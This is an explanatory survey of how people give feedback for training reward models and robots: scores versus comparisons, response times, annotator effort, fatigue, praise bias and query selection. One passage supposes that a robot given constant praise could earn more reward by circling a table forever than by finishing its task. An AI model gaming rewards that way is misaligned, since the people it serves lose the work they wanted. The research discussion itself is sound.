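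### What reward models learn from each form

Training gives a better test of whether the two forms carry different information. NVIDIA's researchers trained reward models from the same starting network on the scores, on the comparisons, or on both. For comparisons, the usual method adjusts the network to minimise

−log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r⁺ − r⁻)))]

where r⁺ is the reward of the preferred answer and r⁻ that of the other. The expression in square brackets is the choice formula with two options and β = 1. This ignores the strength of preference, m, which is 1, 2 or 3. One way to include it is to subtract m from r⁺ − r⁻, so that the network must separate the rewards by a wider margin when the preference is strong. Another is to multiply the whole expression by m, so that a "much better" counts as much as three cases of "slightly better".

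The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 requests that each come with a better and a worse answer.

| What the reward model learned from | Better answer preferred |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, strength as a margin | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, strength as a weight | 92.7% |
| Scores first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

Scores and weighted comparisons did about equally well, and the 0.3-point gap between them could easily be chance on a test of this size. Combining them did slightly better, which suggests that each form adds a little to the other. Written reasons did not help. A model trained to write a reason before naming the better answer reached 88.1%, while one of the same type trained only to name the better answer reached 90.0%.

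The form of question put to human judges can affect how good the finished system looks. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers by Alpaca. People then judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, Alpaca's won 33.9% of the time if picked at random, 39.2% if picked by the score-trained model and 45.1% if picked by the comparison-trained model. When people scored the answers instead, the score-trained model gained 5.0 points over random picking and the comparison-trained model gained 4.3. The comparison-trained model therefore did better when people compared answers, but the two models were practically level when people scored them. With 553 test requests, the 5.9-point gap under comparison is only about twice its standard error,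 and the 0.7-point gap under scoring is far too small to count as a reversal.

A reward model can also learn a bias shared by its annotators or its examples. Wang, Zeng and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers, one correct and the other a version with an error added. The model trained on their English data scored the correct answer higher 84.6% of the time when both were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was long. For the model trained on other languages, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Both models were trained on graded comparisons, so the form of question cannot explain the difference.

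Among language models that act as judges, comparing answers seems to make irrelevant features more influential. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the less favoured answer in each pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases when comparing answers and 9% when scoring them separately. Scoring may be more robust partly because the scores are coarse. In a separate test with answers of equal quality, the judges gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, so a small influence would often not change the scores. These percentages may not apply to people.

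### Marking the passages that need work

One comparison between two long answers gives at most one bit of information, even if the person has spent minutes reading them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) collected more information from that reading by asking annotators to highlight what they liked or disliked in each of two answers and tick reasons from a list before choosing the better answer. On average, annotators marked 0.5 liked and 4.7 disliked passages per answer and ticked 3.8 reasons for each.

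All this took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 seconds for a plain comparison. The extra 36 seconds is very little time for about ten marks and 40 ticks, so people presumably did most of the marking as they read. The requests were deliberately difficult and came with a source document, so reading took up much of the time in both versions. Marking would probably increase the time by a larger percentage if the answers were short and simple.

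CH-Wang and colleagues count 10.4 training pairs from the longer procedure and one from the shorter. The longer procedure yields the comparison itself and one pair for each disliked passage in the two answers, so most of its pairs are synthetic. The language model rewrites the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, and each new version counts as better than the one before, although no person checks this. The researchers acknowledge that a half-revised answer may be worse than the original because its style or purpose is no longer consistent.

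Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, on different kinds of pairs. Four people then compared the resulting models' answers to 40 new requests, and the researchers converted 263 such comparisons into Elo points.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Two answers that a person compared | 277 | 1465 |
| An answer and its first edit | 277 | 1525 |
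| An answer and its complete revision | 277 | 1612 |
| Successive versions, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Successive versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

A lead of 169 points over plain comparisons means that the best model would win about 73% of direct contests. The 95% interval runs from 51% to 81%, so the model is fairly clearly better, but by an uncertain amount. The reduced sample did almost as well as all 1,303 pairs, so the advantage comes from what the pairs contain rather than how many there are. A comparison can only select between two answers the model wrote, whereas a revision based on a person's criticisms can be better than anything the model would usually write. Counting ten pairs against one greatly overstates the gain in information. Whether larger models would benefit remains untested.

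Marks also differ widely between people. Four annotators who judged the same 100 items agreed moderately on which answer was better (0.47 on a chance-corrected measure), but hardly at all on the exact passages they marked or the reasons they gave. They may still have accepted each other's criticisms, since nobody had to mark every fault.

### Asking again three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how consistently people judged pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair used stored information about the person. People could rate either answer "much better" or "slightly better" than the other, or rate the two "about the same".

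Ten people returned after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

| First answer | Same preference after three days |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |

If a person's two answers to the same comparison each have an independent probability p of matching their lasting preference, the answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% corresponds to a p of 80%, or about 0.28 bits per comparison. By the same calculation, a "much better" answer matches the lasting preference about 85% of the time and supplies 0.38 bits, while a "slightly better" answer matches it about 71% of the time and supplies 0.13 bits. These figures are rough because they treat a change to "about the same" as a change of side. With so few comparisons, the gap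 between 74% agreement for "much better" and 59% for "slightly better" could also be due to chance. A language model had selected the pairs for clear differences, so ordinary pairs might produce less stable answers.

The researchers responded by testing their reward models only on "much better" pairs. Discarding unstable answers can reduce noise, but it can also change the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent annotators in two collections of feedback leaned in a particular direction. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some answers do not express a preference, because people will answer a question even if they have no opinion on it.

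Another weakness of stated strength is that people use the labels differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one contractor mostly chose "better", while those from another, who worked on languages other than English, gave many more hesitant judgments. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained people differently, but the second group may also have had easier requests, with smaller differences between the answers.

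### What the time of an answer reveals

How long a person takes to choose may show how strongly they prefer their choice, without an extra question. Someone who loves candles will pick the table with candles at once, while someone who barely cares will hesitate. The drift-diffusion model from psychology describes this relationship mathematically. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) applies it to reward models.

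In this model, a person collects evidence for and against the first option until it reaches a barrier. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at a speed d, the difference in reward between the two options, while random noise pushes it up and down. If it reaches +a, the person chooses the first option, and if it reaches −a, the second. This gives

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ad))

average decision time = (a/d) × tanh(ad)

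where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. When d is zero, the average time is a². The first formula is the usual choice formula with β = 2a, so the model offers an explanation of where β comes from. A cautious person has distant barriers and answers slowly but reliably, while a hasty person has near ones.

If a choice of the first option counts as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, the average choice is tanh(ad). Dividing it by the average time leaves d/a:

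average choice / average time = d/a

Quick, consistent choices therefore indicate a large difference in reward. The table shows the model's predictions for a = 1, with time scaled so that choosing between two equally good options takes ten seconds.

| Difference in reward (d) | Picks the better option | Average time (seconds) | Plain choices needed to match one timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 1 |
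| 1 | 88% | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 3.3 | 34 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 2.5 | 186 |

The last column comes from applying the variance formulas of Sawarni and colleagues to a single pair that people judge many times. Between d = 2 and d = 4, the choices hardly change, but the response time falls by almost half. Response times thus give information about distance in the one-sided comparisons where Thurstone's method has almost none, but they add nothing when the options are equally good.

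Real datasets rarely repeat a question often enough to average the response times for each pair, so Sawarni and colleagues first make rough estimates of the rewards and expected times from all the data. They then correct the rewards using the difference between each actual time and its expected value. They design the correction so that small errors in the expected times have almost no effect. On pairs of generated images, this gave more accurate rewards than learning from choices alone. But a program simulated both the choices and the times with the drift-diffusion model, so the test shows how much the method helps if people behave as the model predicts.

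*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) comes closer to human data by fitting the model to each participant in three existing experiments, then simulating further answers from the fitted models. Given the same total answering time, a learner that used response times misidentified the best option less often than one that used only choices.

Two papers use response times to deal with differences between people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that choices alone are not always enough for a system to adapt to a new kind of person, and that adding response times solves this problem. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate the average preference of an anonymous group. If three members of a family slightly prefer candles and the fourth strongly dislikes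 them, the vote is three to one for candles, but the response times could show that the average preference is against them. This method assumes that everyone has the same barrier, so a hasty person would appear to have strong preferences.

### Reading time and distraction

Actual response times include much more than the time spent deciding. People first have to read the texts, and reading time depends on the length of the texts and the speed of the reader, whatever the reader prefers. Crowdworkers may also be interrupted, and a two-minute interruption looks like a very weak preference. The formulas assume that researchers can subtract a fixed delay for taking in the question, which is more plausible for two pictures than for two essays. If reading takes about six minutes and varies by one minute from pair to pair, a five-second difference in decision time will be almost impossible to detect.

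*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tried to reduce these problems by using only the order of response times. It compares times within groups of similar cases, such as answers by the same person, and trains the reward model to assign larger reward differences to quicker choices. In simulations where some people were generally faster than others, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to match ordinary training.

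They then tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of language-model answers, with four judgments for each pair. Real response times did not help, even when the researchers grouped them by text length. The recorded times also included the time annotators spent stating how strong their preferences were, judging separate qualities and writing justifications. Stated preference strength improved accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

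Agreement between the four annotators worked better than either. Treating unanimous pairs as strong preferences and divided ones as weak raised accuracy by 3.0 points, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Measuring agreement adds no annotation work only if several people are already judging each pair. Response times would take almost no effort to record, but *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* notes that the standard collections of language-model feedback still leave them out.

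## How hard people find each form: a study with a lunar lander and photo captions

Response time doesn't measure how tiring or confusing a person finds a question. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured both response time and this difficulty for four forms of question. Their results are evidence against the common belief that comparisons are the easy form.

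### Four forms in two tasks

Koppol and colleagues recruited 150 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and obtained complete data from 144. Half worked with a simulated lunar lander, which has to land upright between two flags, and the other half with one-word captions for photographs. Everyone answered five questions in each form, and the order of the forms varied from person to person so that practice and tiredness would not favour any one form.

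| Form | Lunar lander | Photo captions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Fly the lander from the keyboard, with four possible actions | Type a caption |
| Thumbs up or down | Judge a video of one flight | Judge one caption |
| Comparison | Pick the better of two videos | Pick the better of two captions |
| Marking | Select the best part of a flight with a slider | Select the parts of the photograph that best justify a caption |

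A thumbs up or down is the simplest kind of rating. Koppol and colleagues group marking with corrections because in both, the person responds to parts of what the machine did.

### Ways to measure effort

One measure of mental load was reaction time on a second task. While answering, people had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Someone absorbed in the main question should notice the change later, so slow reactions suggest a high load.

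People stated their confidence after every question. After each form of question, they rated its mental effort and their frustration from 1 to 9, and said how much they agreed that the form was needlessly complex, that it was easy to use, and that they felt confident using it. The computer recorded how long each answer took, and at the end everyone ranked the four forms.

The frustration question comes from the NASA-TLX, a widely used workload questionnaire that also covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, and how well people think they did. The statements about ease and complexity come from the System Usability Scale. Cui and colleagues cite evidence that workload and usability are separate, so using both may predict performance better than either alone.

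Researchers can also measure effort by counting a person's physical inputs. Hagenow and Shah (2025), in *REALM*, studied a robot that asks for different kinds of help when it is unsure. They counted five units of input for each time step of remote control, one for each time step of correction, and one for a choice between two paths. The robot ran at seven to eight steps a second, so one second of remote control counted as 35 to 40 units, while a choice counted as one unit however long the person thought. This measure captures physical input but hardly any mental effort. By this measure, ten people gave less input when the robot switched between kinds of help than when it asked only for remote control. They also finished sooner. Their NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly, although ten people are too few to rule out a difference.

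### Marking was hardest, and comparing was slower than flying

Marking was the hardest form for people in both of Koppol and colleagues' tasks. It took the longest, and people rated it the most demanding, the most frustrating, the most needlessly complex and the least easy to use. All of these differences were significant. The table shows the significant differences among the other three forms, and its last row gives the full order of preference.

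| Measure | Lunar lander | Photo captions |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | Comparing slower than demonstrating and thumbs | Typing slower than thumbs, but only without extreme times |
| Reported mental effort | Comparing harder than thumbs | None |
| Confidence in each answer | Comparing below demonstrating and thumbs | Demonstrating highest, then thumbs, then comparing |
| Needless complexity | None | Comparing more complex than thumbs |
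| Confidence in using the form | None | Comparing below demonstrating |
| Order of preference | Demonstrating, comparing, thumbs, marking | Thumbs, comparing, demonstrating, marking |

The order of preference places one form above another if more people ranked it higher. Koppol and colleagues did not report testing whether chance could explain the difference between the two orders. People in the lander task preferred making comparisons to giving a thumbs up or down, even though they found comparisons slower and harder, so they did not simply favour the form that took least effort.

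### Why comparing was not the easy form

Demonstrating was among the easiest forms, even though it requires continuous control. People believe comparisons are easy partly because they take only one click. Koppol and colleagues had also expected a form to become harder as the number of possible answers grew. If a flight had ten steps with four possible actions at each, there would be more than a million possible demonstrations and 55 unbroken stretches to mark, but only two answers to a comparison. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people take mental shortcuts and fly the lander without considering every possible flight.

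The time needed to understand the question probably matters too. To compare two flights, a person has to watch two videos and keep both in mind. To fly the lander, they use only a few controls and see the effect of each immediately. The caption task fits this explanation, because the second caption added only one word to read, and comparing was not significantly slower than the other two forms. But the study was not designed to find causes.

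A comparison and a thumbs up or down each give at most 1 bit of information, so in the lander task the comparison took more effort for the same maximum information. But it can distinguish between two successful flights, which would both get a thumbs up.

### How far the lander results reach

Koppol and colleagues used only the simplest version of each form, and other versions may rank differently. Corrections, for example, belong to the same family as marking but can be easier than demonstrations. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 11 people reported much lower mental demand and effort when they corrected a program controlling drones than when they controlled the drones themselves. The drone simulator was complex, whereas the lander had four possible actions.

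The controls also affect how long it takes to give a successful demonstration. In *DexDirect* (2026), ten people demonstrated five tasks to a robot using three control methods, with the same total time for each method. They gave 481 successful demonstrations by guiding the arm directly, and 151 and 28 with the other two systems. With the system that yielded 28, nobody managed to erase a whiteboard or type on a keyboard, because the robot responded late and people struggled to control how hard it pressed on the board.

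Koppol and colleagues reported how confident people were but not how often they were right. Someone who feels confident flying the lander may still crash it, and failed attempts add to the effort of producing a usable demonstration. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), people failed at least five times on average while giving ten successful demonstrations, or at least 1.5 attempts per success. Cui and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no study had directly examined how these differences in effort affect what a machine learns.

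The reaction times also did not match the self-reports. In the caption task, people reacted to the pink circle fastest while marking, which they rated the hardest form. Koppol and colleagues suggest that slower forms gave people more chances to respond to the circle, which may have influenced their reaction times. In the lander task, people reacted more slowly while flying than while giving a thumbs up or down. Flying required them to watch the lander and press keys, so the delay may have come from busy eyes and hands rather than hard thinking.

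### Easier than a score, harder than a thumb

In the seven crowdsourced tasks, workers had to type a number to score each item, which takes more thought than a thumbs up or down. That may be why they compared faster than they scored, which seems to contradict the lander results.

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) timed the simple kind of rating, good or bad. Twenty people watched one- to two-second clips of simulated bodies. They spent 30 minutes rating single clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. They gave 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. The gap was largest for a running cheetah, where the clips in a pair looked very similar and a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. People found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, but liked the two forms equally.

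White and colleagues also measured how well programs learned from ratings and from comparisons, given the same amount of human time. In two tasks with a known score, ratings worked about as well as comparisons or better. This is closer to the evidence that Cui and colleagues found missing, but each task had only seven people, and one person's ratings in the cheetah task led to very poor results.

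More detailed ratings lose this advantage in speed. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, eight people took 10.2 seconds to score a caption from 1 to 5 and 9.5 seconds to compare two captioned images. The paper presents this as support for comparing, but without the slowest participant the times were 9.0 and 8.9 seconds. Reading took up much of the time, and a comparison requires twice as much reading. People judging paintings in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) compared much faster than they rated, as did the lawyers studied by Yang and colleagues.

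| What people judged | Answer about one item | Seconds for that answer | Seconds to compare two items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short clips of simulated bodies | Good or bad | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Photo captions | Score from 1 to 5 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Paintings | Rating | 27.3 | 10.7 |
| Legal answers | Detailed rubric | 284 (median) | 115 (median) |

The tasks also differ in other ways, so the level of detail may not explain the whole pattern. People also differ in how long they take to answer. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the experts' median times ranged from 12 to 46 seconds for rating a painting, but only from 21 to 28 seconds for comparing a pair. Part of these times was due to the software, which required at least 5 seconds of viewing per painting and 10 per pair.

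The choice of pairs also affects how easy people find the comparison. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people compared robot trajectories that three methods had selected. On a seven-point scale for how easy it was to choose, they gave one method 6.0 and the other two 5.0 and 4.5.

Asking people for reasons can add far more time than changing the question's form. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took just under a minute to judge each item, excluding long pauses. Explaining the judgment aloud afterwards took another four and a half to five minutes.

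### Fatigue

Five questions per form are too few to show what happens when people get tired. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, studied ten people with paralysis, for whom answering can be physically demanding. The participants watched recordings of a robot fetching things in a kitchen and gave their preferences for its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them.

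People took 4 minutes 10 seconds to choose settings in a questionnaire and 6 minutes 16 seconds to comment freely in speech or writing. Comparing every possible pair of settings in each situation required 153 comparisons. Shankar and colleagues stopped the task after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, when people had completed about 41. At that rate, all 153 would have taken almost two hours. On every NASA-TLX scale, people reported a higher workload for comparing than for commenting. A robot that selected only the most informative pairs would need fewer comparisons, but Shankar and colleagues believe this would still be too much work for these users.

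Fatigue also carried over from one form to the next. One person made the comparisons immediately before commenting and reported unusually high effort and frustration for both. Without this person, average effort and frustration were lower for commenting than for the questionnaire. Researchers who always used the same order could mistake tiredness caused by one form for the difficulty of another.

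Tired people may also stop thinking about each answer. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average number of identical labels in a row rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches, although the trend was weak for one person. The paper interprets this as answering on autopilot.

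Careful answers can also produce longer runs of the same label if one label is more common than the others. If three labels are equally common and appear in random order, the average run is 1.5 answers. If one label makes up 60% of the answers and the others 20% each, the average is 1.8. Agreement between the three people fell most steeply in the later batches, which makes fatigue more plausible, but harder texts could also have caused the drop.

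### A leaning towards praise

People who train machines with praise and criticism tend to give more praise than criticism. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) showed 14 people recordings of a robot moving a soft toy. Half the attempts succeeded and half failed, and people could press a key at any point to give praise or criticism. The ratio of praise to criticism averaged 1.71 for a robot with a plain face and 2.65 for one with a cute face, but the difference was not significant.

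These ratios are weak evidence of bias, because a failed attempt can contain many good movements that deserve praise. Averaging the ratios also exaggerates the apparent preference for praise. If one person praises twice as often as they criticise and another does the reverse, their average ratio is 1.25. Eggers and colleagues describe a clearer example from an earlier experiment by Knox and Stone, in which 17% of people kept praising a program that played Tetris terribly.

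Too much praise can stop a robot from finishing its task. If a family praises the robot at every step while it carries a fork, it can collect more reward by circling the table forever than by putting the fork down. The tendency to praise also reduces the information in each answer. If someone gives a thumbs up to nine attempts in ten, each answer provides at most 0.47 bits instead of 1.

A general tendency to praise, like a generous mood, cancels out in a comparison. Its effect on advice about which action to take is less clear. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that researchers had not yet tested for this tendency in such advice.

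### Standards that rise and fall

People can praise a behaviour at first and criticise it later, which *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls temporal bias. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people trained a simulated dog that had at first behaved badly, acceptably or well. Their feedback on acceptable behaviour averaged 9.8 points if the dog had behaved badly before and −18.3 if it had already behaved acceptably. They were apparently rewarding improvement. A robot that treats such scores as fixed values will lower its estimate of a behaviour after mastering it.

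Over longer periods, ratings can drift upwards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites research on an online labour market where average scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found the opposite for language models. They analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and can prefer one, call a tie or say both are bad. They included only models whose versions had not changed.

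From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share was 17.1%. The rise was just as large when Chen and colleagues followed individual voters, identified by network address, so changes in who was voting do not explain it. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the requests also made little difference.

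Comparisons were steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend, though it had fallen in the first months of the study, when there were few votes. Visitors' standards for an acceptable answer can therefore rise without changing which answer they think is better.

Because ratings can drift in either direction, a developer has to measure the drift before correcting it. Chen and colleagues estimated each model's drift from votes on pairs of other models that had not changed. Subtracting this estimate reduced the average monthly rise in ratings from 1.40 points to 0.19. A household robot could check for drift by asking the family to score the same few tables every month and seeing whether the scores change.

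## Asking for the right action or for the value of a reward

To answer an action query, a person has to think ahead and work out what the robot should do next. They don't use a rating scale, so there is no scoring standard that could drift. To answer a reward-value query, they need a sense of the scale but don't have to work out the robot's next action.

### One unknown reward, two questions

Suppose a robot can turn right and put down an everyday plate at once, which it knows is worth 3. If it turns left, it earns nothing now, but at the next step it can put down one of the family's good plates for an unknown reward x. A reward one step away counts for only 0.9 times as much as a reward now, and this factor is called the discount. Turning left is therefore better if

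0.9x > 3, or x > 3.33

If the robot asks which way to go and the person answers "left", it learns only that x is above 3.33. The situation fixes this threshold, so to test a different one, the robot needs a different situation, such as one where turning right gives a reward of 5 and the threshold is 5.56. With a reward-value query, the robot can choose the threshold and ask, "Is x at least 5?" If x could be anywhere between 0 and 10, correct answers to seven such questions would narrow it down to a range of 0.08.

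The robot may not need that much precision. If this turn is the only decision that involves the good plates, the robot only needs to know whether x is above 3.33. Suppose all values from 0 to 10 are equally likely. Without asking, the robot should turn left, which gives an average reward of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A correct answer to the action query raises the average to 5.0. A correct answer to "Is x at least 5?" raises it only to 4.875, even though this reward-value query supplies more information (1 bit, compared with 0.92 for the action query). A reward-value query of this form would match the action query only if its threshold were 3.33.

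The reliability of the action answer depends on the person's foresight. Suppose x is 8, but the person gives the next step little thought, applying a discount of 0.3. Turning left then seems worth only 2.4, so they answer "right". The robot assumes a discount of 0.9 and wrongly concludes that x is below 3.33. It loses 7.2 − 3 = 4.2 each time it turns right here, and it will also undervalue good plates in other decisions.

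This person would answer "right" for every x below 10. A robot that believed them would always turn right and earn 3, less than the 4.5 it would average without asking. Asking several times would not correct this bias. If the robot knew that the person's discount was 0.3, it would avoid the mistake, but it would then learn nothing about x from the answer.

People can also give short-sighted advice because they know only part of the situation. Avraham and Mirsky (2024), in *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries*, distinguish two kinds of adviser a learning program can consult. A "teacher" knows the whole system and names the best action even when it looks wrong in the short term, while an "expert" knows only its own part. Someone who knows the kitchen well but not the robot's other jobs that evening is closer to the expert.

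### Asking where the action is hardest to predict

Since each situation has its own threshold, the robot has to choose carefully which situations to ask about. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed asking where the robot is least sure what the person would do. Their method starts with a few demonstrated actions and repeats four steps:

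1. Draw a sample of reward functions, favouring those that best explain the answers so far.
2. Work out the best action in every situation under each sampled reward function.
3. Measure, for each situation, how much the sampled reward functions disagree about the action, using entropy.
4. Ask about the situation with the most disagreement, and add the answer to the data.

The method uses the choice formula from the first section to judge how well a reward function explains an answer. It replaces an option's reward with the action's long-term value, which is the total discounted reward if the robot takes that action and then acts as well as possible.

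Lopes and colleagues measure uncertainty about actions because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. In a corridor with only one way forward, asking for the right action is pointless, however little the robot knows about the rewards.

In a small example of the method, the robot moves left or right among 21 positions numbered from −1 to 1 and has to find the position with the highest reward. The hidden peak is at 0.15. The first demonstrations cover only the three positions at each end, so the peak could be almost anywhere between −0.8 and 0.8. The method then asks about positions 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and after that it has found the best action at every position. This is close to bisection, which halves the remaining range with each question. Melo and Lopes (2013) later built a method explicitly on this kind of search in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse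 Reinforcement Learning*.

In larger tests, where a program gave all the answers, the benefit depended on how the rewards in different places were related. On a 15 by 15 grid with a single goal, the method needed about a third as many answers as asking about random squares to reach the same error. On a 10 by 10 grid where every square had its own unrelated reward, it had no apparent advantage. An answer on one square restricts the possible answers on many others when one goal explains all the actions, but restricts few of them when rewards are unrelated. The benefit for a household robot could therefore be larger if it described tables by a few features, such as neatness and speed, than if it treated every possible table as a separate case.

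### Asking where the answer would improve decisions

A robot can be very unsure about an action that hardly matters. For example, it may not know which of two identical drawers the family would open first, or it may be unsure what to do in a situation it may never reach. Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011), in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, therefore choose the question whose answer should most improve the robot's behaviour from its current state.

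For each possible question, their method goes through the answers the person could give. It updates the probabilities of the reward functions as if the person had given that answer, finds the best plan under the new probabilities, and calculates how much better this plan is than the current one. It then averages these gains, weighting each by the probability of the answer. In the example with the plates, "left" would leave the robot's plan unchanged, so its gain is zero. "Right" has a probability of one third and would lower the expected value of turning left to 1.5, so the robot would gain 1.5 by switching to the plate worth 3. The expected gain is one third of 1.5, or 0.5, which is the difference between 5.0 and 4.5.

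When only the rewards are uncertain, the best plan on average is also the best plan for the average reward function. The method therefore needs to find only one new plan per possible answer, instead of planning separately for thousands of reward functions, which would be slow. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, 2010) had introduced the rule a year earlier and applied it to questions about rewards and about how the world responds to actions. The rule can therefore value action queries and reward-value queries in the same units, and it does this better than a measure in bits, as the plates show.

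Cohn and colleagues compared their rule with that of Lopes and colleagues on a grid of 441 squares with two special regions. Each region could attract or repel the robot, which was not told where the regions were or which effect each had. This left 2,500 possible reward functions. They measured how much long-term value was lost by following the robot's plan instead of the best one.

| Discount | Which rule left the smaller loss |
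|---|---|
| 0.2 | Expected gain for all five questions; the uncertainty rule did about as well as random questions |
| 0.9 | Expected gain for the first four questions |
| 0.99 | Expected gain at first, but uncertainty after four and five questions |
| 0.999 | Expected gain again |

With a discount of 0.2, only the squares near the start matter, and the uncertainty rule wastes questions on distant ones. With 0.999, the robot will spend a very long time in the best region, so the expected-gain rule concentrates its questions on finding that region and mostly ignores the penalties on the way. The result for 0.99 is possible because the expected-gain rule picks the best single question at each step, and four or five questions chosen this way need not make the best set.

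The expected-gain rule also takes more computing. In a second test, a simulated car on a motorway had to learn how much its operator minded collisions, tailgating and trailing behind other cars. Judging a question by expected gain took about 200 times as long as judging it by uncertainty. When both rules had the same time to choose a question, the uncertainty rule did better if that time was under about three seconds, because it could search through many more candidates. A combined method did as well as or better than either rule alone. It ranked 16 random questions by uncertainty, then calculated the expected gain of the top-ranked ones until time ran out.

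A program played the operator in both tests. On the grid it always gave the best action, and in the driving test it answered from a calculated driving plan that was often slightly imperfect. Cohn and colleagues also assumed that the robot knew exactly how the operator expected the world to behave. The results so far show which situations to ask about if people plan well, but not how much harm short-sighted answers would do. The researchers considered action queries natural for people to answer and suggested showing each situation as a video clip or an annotated picture, but they left trials with human operators to future work.

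### Narrowing the rewards with yes-or-no questions

Regan and Boutilier developed a corresponding method for reward-value queries in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009). The robot starts with a lower and an upper bound for each unknown reward. It asks "Is this reward at least b?", and each answer raises the lower bound or reduces the upper one. The robot does not assign probabilities to the values between the bounds. It chooses its plan by minimax regret, which minimizes the worst possible loss.

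For a given set of rewards, the regret of a plan is how far its value falls below that of the best plan. A plan's maximum regret is its largest regret under any rewards within the bounds. The minimax-regret plan is the plan with the smallest maximum regret.

In the example with the plates, x lies between 0 and 10. If the robot turns right, its greatest possible regret is 9 − 3 = 6, when x is 10. If it turns left, its greatest possible regret is 3, when x is 0. It should therefore turn left. (Regan and Boutilier also allow plans that choose at random, and turning left two-thirds of the time would reduce the maximum regret to 2.) Suppose the robot then asks whether x is at least 5. If the answer is "yes", turning left is better for every remaining value, so its maximum regret is zero and the robot can stop, although x could still be anything from 5 to 10. If the answer is "no", turning right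 has the smaller maximum regret, 1.5, and the robot may need to ask again.

A more familiar cautious rule, maximin, picks the plan with the best worst-case value. A robot following it would turn right at the start, because turning right guarantees 3 and turning left might earn nothing. Minimax regret is less cautious because it also takes into account the reward the robot would miss.

When many rewards are unknown, the robot has to decide which to ask about. Regan and Boutilier tried two rules, both of which set b halfway between the bounds. One picks the reward with the widest gap between its bounds. The other multiplies each gap by how often the robot would collect that reward, either under its current plan or under the rival plan that maximizes its regret, so the robot doesn't ask about rewards that neither plan would collect.

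The weighted rule reduced regret faster but left far more uncertainty. After the last question, the gaps still had 67.8% of their original total width, compared with 15.6% under the widest-gap rule. It produced no questions about most rewards and up to eight about a few important ones. Like the expected-gain rule for actions, it did better by ignoring uncertainty that does not affect decisions.

| Problem | Unknown reward values | Questions (weighted rule) | Maximum regret left |
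|---|---|---|---|
| Small random problems | 50 | Fewer than 100 | None |
| Sharing computing resources between two servers | 900 | 200 | Almost none |
| Prompting a person with dementia | 12 | About 12 | 20% of the initial amount |
| Prompting a person with dementia | 12 | About 60 | None |

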